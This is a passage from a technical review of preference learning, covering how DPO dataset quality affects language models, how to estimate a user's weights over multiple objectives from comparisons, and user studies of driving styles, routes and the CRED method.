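| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 comparisons | – | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset matched the original, and even responses from a model that scored more than 11 points below the starting model helped. In an earlier test on Llama 3.1 8B, imitating weak responses lowered the average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on pairs with those same responses as the preferred ones raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

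A simplified proof explains how this can work. Suppose the correct rule for classifying examples is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and each model has its own direction. The closer a model's direction is to the correct one, the more accurate the model. Let θ₊ and θ₋ be the directions of the better and worse teachers, each of length 1. Training a student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along

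θ₊ − θ₋

This step always has a component in the correct direction, because θ₊ is closer to it than θ₋ is. The rest of the step is error, which can be harmful if it reinforces the student's own mistakes. With many dimensions, random errors rarely do this. For example, if the student is 80 per cent accurate and the teachers are 70 and 60 per cent accurate, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training also has to stop before the teachers' errors accumulate.

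In one of the language-model experiments, training went too far. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about six bold headings per response. After Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. It learned from the comparisons that more headings were better, but none of them included a response with too many. The same gap could explain why SVSL's reward model ranked its dataset well but still produced useless firefighting agents.

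A quality gap between the preferred and rejected responses does not always help. Geng and colleagues trained on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Training Tülu to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than before training. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further. Geng and colleagues observed both falling in these runs and suspect that the model was learning to avoid good responses.

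### Better responses or a wider gap?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, started from the same Tülu model but reached a different conclusion. They argue that the quality of the preferred response matters most and the rejected response matters much less. They used a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, then built datasets that separately varied the preferred response's quality and the gap in quality between the preferred and rejected responses. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to open-ended requests. The starting model scored 12.7.

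| What changed | Score of preferred responses | Gap to rejected responses | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better responses, wide gap | −5.15 to −2.98 | 3.45 to 3.54 | 24.3 to 33.0 |
| Better responses, narrow gap | −6.59 to −3.56 | 1.49 to 1.34 | 21.3 to 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same preferred responses | −2.98 | 1.92 to 3.54 | 31.6 to 33.0 |
| Wider gap, same preferred responses | −3.56 | 1.34 to 4.51 | 28.4 to 29.2 |

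Improving the preferred responses added 7 to 9 points, while widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses added about 1. In another test, training the model only to imitate the best responses scored 35.8, close to the 37.6 from DPO, which paired those responses with rejected ones from the model itself. Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO in this setting mostly teaches the model to imitate. By contrast, Geng and colleagues found that DPO on pairs preferring a 3B model's response over a 1.5B model's improved the 11-benchmark average more than imitating the 72B model did.

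Pan and colleagues support their view with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss, assuming independent draws of preferred and rejected responses:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( π₊(y|x) / π₋(y|x) )^(1/β)

Here π₊ and π₋ are the frequencies of response y among the preferred and the rejected responses, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the starting model, π₋ cancels π_ref and the trained model reproduces the preferred responses, so it cannot be better than its data. But Pan and colleagues note that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, the formula raises the ratio π₊/π₋ to the tenth power, so a response that is 1.2 times as common among the preferred responses as among the rejected ones becomes about six times as likely relative to one equally common in both. The formula therefore allows the model to go beyond its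 examples, as it did with the bold headings.

The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Even the weakest dataset in Pan and colleagues' comparison of quality and gap raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 21.3, and the small effect of widening the gap fits the plateau that Geng and colleagues found. Geng and colleagues also found that better preferred responses help until they reach the starting model's level. If many of Pan and colleagues' responses were below that level, both findings could be correct. The papers scored responses on different scales, so we can't check this directly. The benchmark matters too, since Pan and colleagues' largest effects were on AlpacaEval, while differences on tests of knowledge and mathematics were only a few points.

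The safest reading of both papers is that a developer should use preferred responses that are at least as good as the model's own and clearly better than the rejected ones, without spending much effort on making the rejected ones worse. However, both papers treat quality as a single scale, and neither tests what happens when a response is better for one judge and worse for another.

### Poor options can change the ranking of good ones

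When judges disagree, the mix of responses in a dataset can change which one the model ranks highest. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which raising one response's share of the data from 2 to 4 per cent reverses DPO's ranking of two others. Collecting more data from the same mix does not solve the problem.

In the delivery robot example, 55 per cent of judges have a speed weight of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1. A wins about 53 per cent of its comparisons with C, so a single Bradley–Terry model fitted to everyone's answers ranks A above C. If D is added, A wins only 57 per cent of its comparisons with D, because the majority prefers A but most of the minority prefers D. C wins 88 per cent of its comparisons with D, because both groups prefer C.

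If we draw pairs at random from a pool where A and C are equally common, the fitted model ranks the options by their average win rate against the pool. C overtakes A once D makes up more than about 8 per cent of the pool, even though no judge has changed their mind about A and C and nobody should choose D.

In this case, adding D improves the ranking by moving C above A, since C is worth 6 to the average judge and A only 5.4. Adding E instead would leave A on top, however much of the pool E made up, because A wins 53 per cent of its comparisons with E and C wins 52 per cent.

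## Promptable Behaviors: finding one person's weights from comparisons

Sometimes the options' scores on each objective are already known, and only a person's weights are missing. The delivery company knows that A scores (10, 0) and C scores (6, 6), and needs to find the customer's w. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) calls this the "dual" of learning the objectives. Finding the weights is a much smaller problem, because with five objectives only four numbers are unknown.

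In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) train one weight-conditioned policy for a household robot and then freeze it. They estimate each user's weights from a demonstration, comparisons or a written instruction, so the policy needs no further training for a new user.

### One policy for many households

The robot sees the house only through a camera. In the main task, it has up to 500 steps to find a given type of object, such as an apple, and must stop within a metre of it. In a second task, it has to get as far as possible from where it started. Both tasks take place in two simulators. In the larger one, ProcTHOR, the object-finding policy was trained in 10,000 houses and tested in 67 new ones.

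The object-finding task has five objectives: finishing quickly, taking a direct path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. The safety score falls when the robot is close to obstacles or places where it could get stuck. The robot gets a fixed bonus for success, whatever the weights are. During training, the algorithm draws the weights for each episode uniformly from all possible weight vectors.

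The policy responds to some weights much more than others. When house exploration had four times the weight of each other objective, its normalised score rose from 0.34 to 1.00, and the average episode grew from 86 steps to 159. But prioritising time produced similar behaviour to prioritising safety. Episodes lasted about 52 steps in both cases, the time scores were equal, and the safety scores were 0.77 and 0.83. Comparing such trajectories would reveal little about which objective a user values more.

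### Fitting weights to answers

In the basic comparison method, the user watches two trajectories and picks the better one, or skips the question if they are too similar. The algorithm already knows each trajectory's score vector, r(τ). It applies the Bradley–Terry model and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable:

maximise over w: the sum of log σ( w · r(chosen) − w · r(rejected) )

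Suppose a customer compares A with C ten times and picks A seven times. Under the model, the probability of picking A is σ(10w − 6), which equals 0.7 when w is about 0.68, so the estimate of w is about 0.68. If the customer picks A all ten times, the likelihood keeps rising with w and the estimate is 1, although someone with w = 0.9 would often give the same answers.

In the experiments, this tendency towards extremes was so strong that the method put all the weight on one objective when it learned from single pairs, even after 500 answers. A likely cause is small score differences, which make the log-likelihood almost linear in the weights. Its maximum then lies at a corner, where one objective has all the weight.

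### Why groups give a clearer signal

A single trajectory is a noisy sample of what a policy does. A robot that usually avoids furniture may start in a cramped room and do badly, and the user may then reject the weights that suit them best. Hwang and colleagues therefore also ask the user to choose between two groups of trajectories, each generated with a different set of weights. Chance differences partly cancel within a group, while the differences caused by the weights remain.

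Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for Promptable Behaviors*, analyse a version in which the user compares two groups of trajectories pair by pair, and a group wins if the user prefers its trajectory in more than a set share of the pairs. They assume that each pair favours the right group 67 per cent of the time, so a single pair favours the wrong group about one time in three. With five pairs and a threshold of two-thirds, a group needs four wins. The wrong group reaches four less than 5 per cent of the time, but the right group does so only 46 per cent of the time, so about half the questions produce no winner. These figures are only a guide, because users in the experiment gave one overall judgement of each pair of groups.

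Each answer also rules out part of the range of possible weights. If the user prefers the group that explores more, the algorithm discards the region of weights that produced the other group. After the last answer, it fits the weights by maximum likelihood within the remaining region. Discarding regions speeds up the search, but a mistaken answer can eliminate the true weights. The group method differs from the single-pair method in this discarding step as well as in group size.

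### Demonstrations and written instructions

For a demonstration, the user steers the robot through one episode. The algorithm then searches for the weights under which the frozen policy would most probably have taken the same actions:

minimise over w: −Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, w)

Promptable Behaviors starts from several weight vectors and averages the results. Only five numbers change, so this is much quicker than learning a new reward model. But, as with the search for hidden weights in envelope Q-learning, many different weights can fit the same behaviour.

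Users can also write an instruction, such as "I'm getting late to an important meeting". ChatGPT receives the instruction with definitions of the objectives and returns five weights. The researchers also tried adding six worked examples from human experts and asking for step-by-step reasoning.

### Results for the three methods

Real users gave demonstrations and comparisons for five imagined scenarios, such as being in a hurry or searching at midnight while a child sleeps. Experts set the "true" weights for each scenario. The table gives the cosine similarity between the estimated weights u and the experts' weights v, u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which equals 1 when the two sets of weights have the same proportions. It also gives the win rate from a separate evaluation by five people.

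| Source of the weights | Answers | Trajectories watched | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration | – | – | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | – |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| ChatGPT with step-by-step reasoning | – | – | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Groups of two reached a higher similarity than single pairs did, using a twentieth of the answers and a tenth of the viewing. Larger groups can raise similarity further for the same number of answers, but they take longer to watch. With ten answers, similarity was 0.862 for groups of five and 0.793 for groups of two.

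Equal weights can score well on this measure without any information about the user. The experts' examples for ChatGPT typically gave the main objective a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. If the true weights looked like this, equal weights would have a similarity of 0.71, the same as the result for the demonstration and higher than ChatGPT's. Putting all the weight on an objective chosen at random would average 0.32, not far below the result for 50 single pairs.

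Similar weights can also lead to different behaviour. For the delivery robot, speed weights of 0.55 and 0.65 have a similarity of 0.98, but the first leads to C and the second to A. Weights of 0.7 and 1 have a lower similarity, 0.92, but both lead to A. The users were also acting out scenarios whose weights someone else had chosen, so a high similarity shows that they and the experts understood the scenario alike, not that the method found anyone's own weights.

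The worked examples did not help ChatGPT. Adding them changed its similarity from 0.530 to 0.529 without step-by-step reasoning, and from 0.614 to 0.482 with it. The prompt printed in the 2023 preprint may explain this. It lists safety fourth and object exploration fifth, but two of its examples put safety's weight fifth. The 2024 supplement corrects the order of the weights but reports the same scores. If the experiment used the earlier prompt, the examples would have made ChatGPT more likely to confuse the two objectives.

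### A 17.8 per cent advantage

The human evaluation tested behaviour instead of weights. In the 2024 conference version of *Promptable Behaviors*, five participants read a scenario and watched two trajectories, one produced with the weights estimated for that scenario and one with the weights for a different one. The win rate is how often they preferred the trajectory produced with the scenario's own weights, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

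Hwang and colleagues report that group comparison was 17.8 per cent more effective than pairwise comparison. This is a relative increase in win rate, from 55.2 to 65.0 per cent, or 9.8 percentage points. All three comparison methods in the evaluation used 100 trajectories, so viewing time doesn't explain the gap. The evaluation left out the weights from 500 single pairs, which would have been a stronger baseline.

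Each participant judged 50 pairs per method, giving 250 judgements. If these were independent, each win rate would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The result for single pairs is therefore hard to distinguish from guessing, while the lead of groups of two is probably real. Hwang and colleagues report an average p-value of 0.021. Even with the best method, people failed to match the resulting behaviour to the scenario about a third of the time. Some of those failures may come from the policy rather than the estimated weights, because the policy behaves similarly under some different weights.

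ChatGPT's weights had a lower similarity score than those from groups of five but a slightly higher win rate, which is another reason not to treat the similarity score as a measure of how satisfied a user would be.

### Keeping several answers open

A Bayesian estimate avoids extreme weights after a few answers. It starts with a probability distribution over weights and updates it after each answer. If every w is equally likely at first and the customer picks A over C all ten times, the average of the updated distribution is 0.90, whereas maximum likelihood gives 1.

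*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. It starts from a Dirichlet distribution centred on equal weights and uses the average of the updated distribution to merge expert models, as Rewarded Soups does. With 100 comparisons from each simulated user, judges playing those users preferred the result to an equal merge in 92 per cent of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77 per cent for image captions and 64 per cent for stories.

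The distribution also shows how uncertain the person's weights remain. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true weights about 89 per cent of the time after only 10 or 25 comparisons. More comparisons do not always narrow the intervals, because each one gives information only about the objectives on which its options differ. If every pair differs only in speed, the answers cannot show how to divide the remaining weight between safety and comfort.

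The Bayesian weights varied less between samples of answers than the maximum-likelihood weights did, but the simulated users often preferred the outputs produced with maximum likelihood. Shen and colleagues point out that even the correct weights may not be the best proportions for merging the experts.

The choice of questions also matters. In the human trial of *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), an algorithm chose each volunteer's first 15 questions, and the next 15 were random.

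### A binary search for w

With careful choice of questions, each answer can halve the range of possible weights. Comparing A with B tests whether w is above 0.5, because both score 5 there. Mixtures move this threshold. If the robot follows A with probability p and B otherwise, the mixture ties with C at

w = (p − 0.4) / (2p − 1)

Here p runs from 0.6 to 1, which covers every w from 0.6 upwards. Other mixtures cover the rest of the range. Suppose the customer's hidden weight is 0.7 and they cannot notice differences in weighted score smaller than 0.1.

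| Options | Tie at w | Scores for this customer | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, or B | 0.5 | 7 and 3 | A | 0.5 to 1 |
| 70% A and 30% B, or C | 0.75 | 5.8 and 6 | C | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 90% A and 10% B, or C | 0.625 | 6.6 and 6 | the mixture | 0.625 to 0.75 |
| 77% A and 23% B, or C | 0.69 | 6.1 and 6 | can't tell | close to 0.69 |

The third answer already settles the policy, since A is best for every w above 0.6. The fourth only refines the estimate.

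### The algorithm of Shao and colleagues

With more objectives, there is no single line to search. Shao and colleagues break the problem into several one-dimensional searches. They assume that the algorithm knows the environment, that no score is negative, and that the agent can do nothing and score zero on every objective. For k objectives, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It computes the best policy for each objective alone and asks the user to compare them. The winner of these k − 1 comparisons becomes the benchmark.
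2. It computes further policies whose score vectors are linearly independent of the earlier ones, which means that none is a weighted combination of the others. It looks for large differences, because small ones would make the later estimates unreliable. The user answers no questions at this stage.
3. For each further policy, it finds how valuable the policy is to the user relative to the benchmark. It does this with a binary search, mixing the more valuable of the two with doing nothing until the user can't tell the options apart.
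4. Each of these ratios gives a linear equation in the weights. The algorithm solves the equations and computes the best policy for the resulting weights.

For the customer with w = 0.7, the benchmark A scores 7 and B scores 3. Following A on 43 per cent of days and staying in the depot on the rest is worth about as much as following B every day. So 0.43 × 10w = 10(1 − w), which gives w = 0.70. Comparing A with B alone would show only that w is above 0.5.

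The smallest difference the user can notice, ε, limits the precision. With k objectives, there are at most k − 1 searches, and the number of questions in each grows as log(k/ε), so the total grows as k log(k/ε). This growth is quasilinear, so doubling the number of objectives slightly more than doubles the number of questions.

The guarantee on the final policy is weaker. In the better of Shao and colleagues' two versions, the loss is at most proportional to k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3), so making this bound ten times smaller requires a user who notices differences a thousand times smaller. They leave open whether a better bound is possible.

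Doing nothing is also hard to define in some tasks. For choosing coffee beans, Shao and colleagues suggest diluting the coffee with water as the equivalent of doing nothing. A delivery robot that stays in its depot is slow but perfectly safe, so a customer may not regard it as scoring zero on safety.

### When the user makes mistakes

The algorithm assumes that the user never errs when the difference is larger than ε. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the customer in the second question above would choose C over the mixture only 55 per cent of the time, because C scores 6 and the mixture scores 5.8. A wrong answer would narrow the range to 0.75 to 1, which excludes the true weight.

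Repeating the question would help, but the majority answer would need about 270 repetitions to be right 95 per cent of the time. A binary search uses few questions because it moves towards close comparisons, which an inconsistent person answers least reliably. A Bayesian version would lower the probability of weights that fit an answer poorly instead of eliminating them, so later answers could correct the mistake.

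### Summarising a policy in a few trips

Shao and colleagues can replace each policy with a small set of trajectories and their probabilities, so the user does not have to compare full policies. By Carathéodory's theorem, any average of points in k dimensions is also a weighted average of at most k + 1 of those points, so for k objectives, k + 1 trajectories are always enough to match the policy's average scores exactly.

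The algorithm builds trajectories one step at a time, because listing every possible trajectory would take far too long. It starts with at most k + 1 one-step trajectories that preserve the average. It then extends each by one step in every possible way, reduces the set to at most k + 1 again, and repeats until the trajectories are complete.

A random sample, like the groups in *Promptable Behaviors*, would be simpler but could leave out rare events. If a car crashes once in 10,000 trips, a user who cares only about safety would probably see no crash in a sample of any reasonable size. An exact summary includes the crash in its average.

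However, the summary may preserve only the average. Suppose a policy produces four trips equally often, with scores of (10, 0), (2, 8), (6, 6) and (6, 2). Their average is (6, 4). An even mixture of the first two has the same average, and so does an even mixture of the last two. Speed appears to vary widely in the first summary and to stay constant in the second. A user with linear weights would value the two summaries equally, as the theory assumes, but someone who dislikes unpredictable deliveries would not.

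### Moving along the front to the matching policy

A weight-conditioned policy can use the weights as soon as they are known. *Efficient Preference Alignment via Pareto Exploration (Student Abstract)* (Liu, Kong and Zhang, 2026) instead starts with an ordinary policy trained on equal weights. A language model writes the reward function for each objective. The algorithm fits the weights to comparisons, then adjusts the policy to suit them, and can repeat both steps if the user's answers change.

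Ordinary retraining might take the policy away from the Pareto front before it reaches the new optimum. To stay close to the front, the method borrows a calculation from Ma, Du and Matusik (2020), in *Efficient Continuous Pareto Exploration in Multi-Task Learning*. Let fᵢ(θ) be the loss on objective i for a network with parameters θ. At a Pareto-optimal point, there are weights αᵢ for which the gradients cancel:

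Σ αᵢ ∇fᵢ(θ) = 0

If the weights change by small amounts dαᵢ, the gradients must cancel again at the new point, θ + v. To a first approximation, this requires

H v = −Σ dαᵢ ∇fᵢ(θ), where H = Σ αᵢ ∇²fᵢ(θ)

H describes how the gradients change as the parameters move, and v is a direction along the front. For example, if the losses θ² and (θ − 1)² have weights α and 1 − α, the optimum is θ = 1 − α. When α changes by dα, the optimum moves by −dα, which is the v that the formula gives.

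H is too large to write out for a neural network, but an iterative solver needs only its product with a given vector, which is cheap to compute. Ma and colleagues found that 50 iterations usually gave good directions, even with millions of parameters. Liu and colleagues add this direction to the normal training step, so that each update is proportional to

−∇J(θ) + λv

Here J is the policy's loss under the new weights and λ sets how strongly the update follows the front.

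They describe v as a safe path that avoids worse performance on any objective. This cannot be right for a policy already on the front, where improving one objective means worsening another. Following the front can avoid only unnecessary losses. The calculation also works only if the best policy changes smoothly with the weights, so it would not work for the delivery robot's jump from C to A.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated robot-arm tasks, running each five times. On unlocking a door and opening a window, it learned faster and more steadily than a method in which a language model writes the whole reward, and its final success rate was close to that of a policy trained on an expert's reward. On opening a cabinet, it did better than the policy trained on the expert's reward. However, success rate does not measure whether the robot made the trade-offs a person wanted. The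 methods compared also differed in both reward and training method, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from following the front.

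## User studies: people comparing driving styles and routes

Fitting weights to someone's comparisons makes sense only if the weights describe what that person wants. A good test would ask people what matters to them and have the same people choose between behaviours. Three user studies come close to this, although it was not the main aim of any of them.

### Five driving styles, judged on five criteria

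Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, recruited 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants judged a simulated self-driving car with five policies, each built from different weights on features such as speed, lane position and distance from obstacles:

- Slow keeps to the right-most lane and drives slowly.
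- Fast keeps to the left-most lane and drives as fast as possible.
- Careful moves forward conservatively and avoids collisions.
- Magnet steers towards other cars and obstacles.
- Overtaker prefers the centre lane and moves ahead of other cars.

For each of the ten possible pairs of cars, participants watched overhead animations of both cars on an empty road, a road with cones and a road with traffic. They said which car was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to collide. They also chose the car they would want to take them to their destination, and rated the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5.

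Participants preferred Careful overall to every other policy, choosing it 75 per cent of the time over Slow, 70 per cent over Fast, 61 per cent over Overtaker and 57 per cent over Magnet. Careful also ranked first when the researchers combined the five criteria using each of nine weight vectors, including one from the importance ratings and two fitted to the overall choices.

Magnet steers towards obstacles, yet participants split evenly on whether it or Slow was less likely to collide, so the animations may not have conveyed risk well.

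### A target instead of weights

Bhatia and colleagues propose an alternative to weighted sums. The designer specifies a target set S of acceptable win rates, such as at least 40 per cent on both comfort and speed. The algorithm then looks for a randomised policy π that comes as close as possible to the target, whatever it is compared with:

minimise over π: max over π′ of the distance from P(π, π′) to S

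Here P(π, π′) lists how often π beats π′ on each criterion, and the opponent π′ can also be a random mixture. In the driving study, the distance is the largest shortfall on any one criterion. The researchers call the solution the Blackwell winner, after David Blackwell's 1956 work on games with several payoffs.

Suppose a comfortable car beats a fast one 80 per cent of the time on comfort but only 20 per cent of the time on speed. If the target is 40 per cent on each, the comfortable car falls 20 points short on speed, and the fast car falls 20 points short on comfort. A car that chooses between the two styles with equal probability comes closer to the target. Since a style wins 50 per cent of comparisons with itself, this car should beat the fast one 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 50 = 65 per cent of the time on comfort and 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 per cent of the time on speed. Against the comfortable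 car, the two figures swap. The mixture is never more than 5 points short, which makes it the Blackwell winner.

No weighted sum of the two win rates makes this policy the unique best choice, as with the delivery robot's mixtures of A and C. With equal weights every policy ties, and with any other weights one of the two original cars scores highest.

### One mixture won and one lost

The researchers chose two target sets before collecting data. The first required a win rate of at least 40 per cent on collision risk, 20 per cent on quickness and 30 per cent on everything else. Its Blackwell winner, R1, mixed all five policies. The second required 25 per cent on every criterion, and win rates on aggressiveness and collision risk that added up to at least 90 per cent. Its winner, R2, was 65 per cent Overtaker and 31 per cent Careful. Both cars drew a new policy from their mixture every 18 steps,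 in scenes lasting 20 or 80 steps.

In a second round, 41 people compared the mixtures with the original five policies. They preferred R2 to Careful in 66 per cent of overall choices and to Overtaker in 51 per cent. They preferred R1 to Careful in only 29 per cent.

Bhatia and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for R2 beating Careful. But they set out to show that at least one of the two mixtures would beat Careful, and a standard correction for testing two mixtures doubles the p-value to 0.06. The result also depends heavily on the target set, since the other reasonable-looking target produced a clear loss. Reviewers raised this problem in NeurIPS's public record of the paper's reviews, *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2020), and one asked whether the target set could come from the users instead of the designer.

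The theory's main assumption also has a problem. The algorithm predicts a mixture's win rate on each criterion by averaging the win rates of its parts, as in the comfort and speed example. These predictions can be checked against the published data. The table gives win rates against Careful, in per cent.

| Question | R1, predicted | R1, observed | R2, predicted | R2, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
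| Less aggressive | 44 | 22 | 45 | 66 |
| More predictable | 45 | 32 | 44 | 61 |
| Quicker | 47 | 76 | 43 | 44 |
| More conservative | 44 | 20 | 44 | 71 |
| Lower collision risk | 44 | 32 | 45 | 59 |
| Overall choice | 40 | 29 | 42 | 66 |

Bhatia and colleagues used separate criteria because they expected averaging to fail for the overall choice. But averaging also fails on the criteria themselves, where nine of the ten predictions are wrong by at least 12 points. With 41 people, each observed figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the gaps. R1 should have met its target against Careful but missed it on aggressiveness, conservativeness and collision risk.

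A car that switches styles may behave in ways that neither style does alone. The two rounds also had different participants. People may also form a general impression of a car that affects their answers on several criteria, which would explain why R2 did well on four of them at once. If so, asking about criteria separately provides less independent information than it seems to.

### Importance ratings against overall choices

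Converted into weights, the average importance ratings were almost equal:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Less aggressive | 0.21 |
| More predictable | 0.19 |
| Quicker | 0.20 |
| More conservative | 0.18 |
| Lower collision risk | 0.22 |

The rating scale partly explains this. Someone who gives collision risk a 5 and everything else a 4 ends up with a weight of 0.24 for collision risk and 0.19 for each of the others, even if collision risk matters far more to them. Averaging over participants can also hide individuals with strong and opposite views.

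Averaging the win rates on the five criteria with these weights correctly predicts the favourite in all eight pairs where the overall vote was not tied. But it underestimates some of the majorities. For example, it predicts that 59 per cent of people would choose Careful over Slow, when 75 per cent did. Equal weights give the same predictions to within half a percentage point, so the ratings make almost no difference.

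No other weights would fit all the results either. Against Slow, Careful won 75 per cent of the comparisons on quickness and at most 59 per cent on any other criterion, so matching its overall 75 per cent would require putting all the weight on quickness. Against Fast, Careful won only 11 per cent of the comparisons on quickness and about 70 per cent on each of the other criteria, so matching its overall 70 per cent would require putting no weight on quickness.

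This rules out a weighted average of win rates, but not a weighted sum of scores. The Bradley–Terry model can convert each win rate into a score gap, and a consistency parameter β can then multiply the weighted sum of the gaps. With β at about 3, a weight of 0.18 on quickness and the rest divided equally, the model fits both of Careful's results. These weights are close to the ones people reported. However, it also predicts that Overtaker would beat Slow 81 per cent of the time, and Overtaker won only 66 per cent.

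The choice of criteria also affects the weights. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that several criteria overlap, such as low aggression and low collision risk. These two and conservativeness together receive 61 per cent of the weight, while quickness gets 20 per cent. If the questionnaire had combined the three into a single question about caution, and people had still rated everything about equally, caution would have received only about a third of the weight. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) lists a 1988 experiment in which Weber and colleagues examined how splitting an objective affected the weights of 256 business students.

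### Four ways to ask for the same weights

Chen and Parker (2021), in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers about a robot crossing a grid. The robot had to keep its route short, avoid risk and collect packages along the way. Each person expressed their weights in four ways:

1. They typed a percentage for each objective, with a total of 100.
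2. They rated the importance of each objective on a scale.
3. They compared the names of the objectives in pairs, such as distance against risk.
4. They compared routes in pairs, where each route was the best for one objective.

The researchers expected the methods to disagree, so they kept the lowest and highest weight for each objective as a range. If someone's four answers gave distance weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the range would be 0.3 to 0.6. The paper does not report how wide these ranges were or how closely any two methods agreed, so the study does not show whether people's typed weights match their choices.

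Some disagreement is inevitable, even for a perfectly consistent person, because the questions differ in meaning. Suppose the fastest route scores (10, 4) on speed and safety and the safest scores (0, 10). Someone with weights of 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on safety should say that safety matters more when asked to compare the objectives by name. But they should also choose the fastest route, which is worth 6.4 to them, over the safest, which is worth 6. Comparing names doesn't account for how much safety the faster route gives up. It also provides little detail about the weights, because three questions with two possible answers each can produce at most eight sets of weights.

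Next, the researchers used each person's ranges to plan routes on three maps. For each map, participants saw a route that fitted their ranges beside an arbitrary one that did not, without knowing which was which. They chose the fitted route 63 per cent of the time overall (71, 59 and 60 per cent on the individual maps). They also said it reflected their priorities more accurately and was more satisfying.

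This is similar to the 65 per cent win rate for the best comparison method in *Promptable Behaviors*, but the test was not very demanding, because the fitted route only had to beat one that ignored the person's answers. A route based on equal weights might have done as well. The comparison also does not show which of the four methods worked best. Comparing four routes, each planned with the weights from one method, would have been more informative.

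Participants also compared the single fitted route with a plan that marked several acceptable routes. Wider ranges of weights generally allow more such alternatives. Participants said the plan with several routes gave them more information in 71 per cent of cases, but they liked it better in only about half and were more satisfied with it in 56 per cent. The researchers report the satisfaction result as statistically significant, but their test treats each person's three answers as independent. If people tended to answer the same way on every map, the 56 per cent could easily be due to chance.

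### CRED: choosing what to show

Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, studied how the options shown to a person affect the weights an algorithm learns. Their method makes a Bayesian estimate of the weights and chooses each question to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible:

information gain = H(w) − E[ H(w | answer) ]

H measures the uncertainty about the weights, and the second term is the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer.

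In the delivery robot example, if a customer's weight on speed is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, identifying it takes one bit of information. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing C with D provides no information, comparing A with C provides 0.41 bits and comparing A with B provides 0.87 bits.

To find pairs like A and B, CRED samples a varied set of weight vectors, plans the best trajectory under each and picks the most informative pair. It also searches for an environment that makes the pair more informative. For example, if every route to a customer crosses the same stretch of asphalt, no pair of routes can show how much someone dislikes asphalt. CRED can change the simulated road surfaces so that a route can avoid it.

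Twenty-five people recruited on a university campus tried CRED and two other methods on two tasks. A robot arm carried coffee across a cluttered table in the first task, and a delivery robot crossed a street network in the second. Participants answered six questions per task, each time choosing which of two trajectories, drawn as arrows, they preferred. One comparison method selected from pre-generated random trajectories in randomly varied environments, and the other followed the current best estimate of the weights, with some random exploration.

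The table gives medians. The first two rows show the correlation between the learned reward and the reward the researchers considered correct, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Measure | CRED | Pre-generated trajectories | Current best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee task, correlation | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Delivery task, correlation | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
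| Mental workload, lower is better | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

All of CRED's advantages in correlation were statistically significant except the one over pre-generated trajectories in the coffee task. The same people had the same goals with each method, so this is good evidence that the options shown affect the weights inferred from a few answers.

The study also shows a limitation of scripted teachers. In simulated tests of the delivery task, pre-generated trajectories in random environments were competitive with CRED. They did not have to reach the customer, so they were more varied and therefore more informative when a program gave the feedback. This method did clearly worse with real people, and Tung and colleagues say its trajectories were harder to interpret.

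However, the instructions set the participants' goals, as in LEMUR's two-person trial. Participants had to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and the researchers told them that crossing grass might use more energy. The researchers then turned these instructions into penalties of 5 for asphalt, 2 for grass and 1 for path length, before rescaling. Someone who avoided asphalt but didn't mind grass would have followed the instructions and still received a lower score. The correlations therefore measure how well CRED recovered the researchers' interpretation of the task, not what the participants wanted.

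Studies of this kind often assign participants a goal because this gives researchers a correct answer to measure against. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), participants chose AI-generated magazine covers to match a given balance of realism and vivid colour.

### Displayed scores, wording and answer formats

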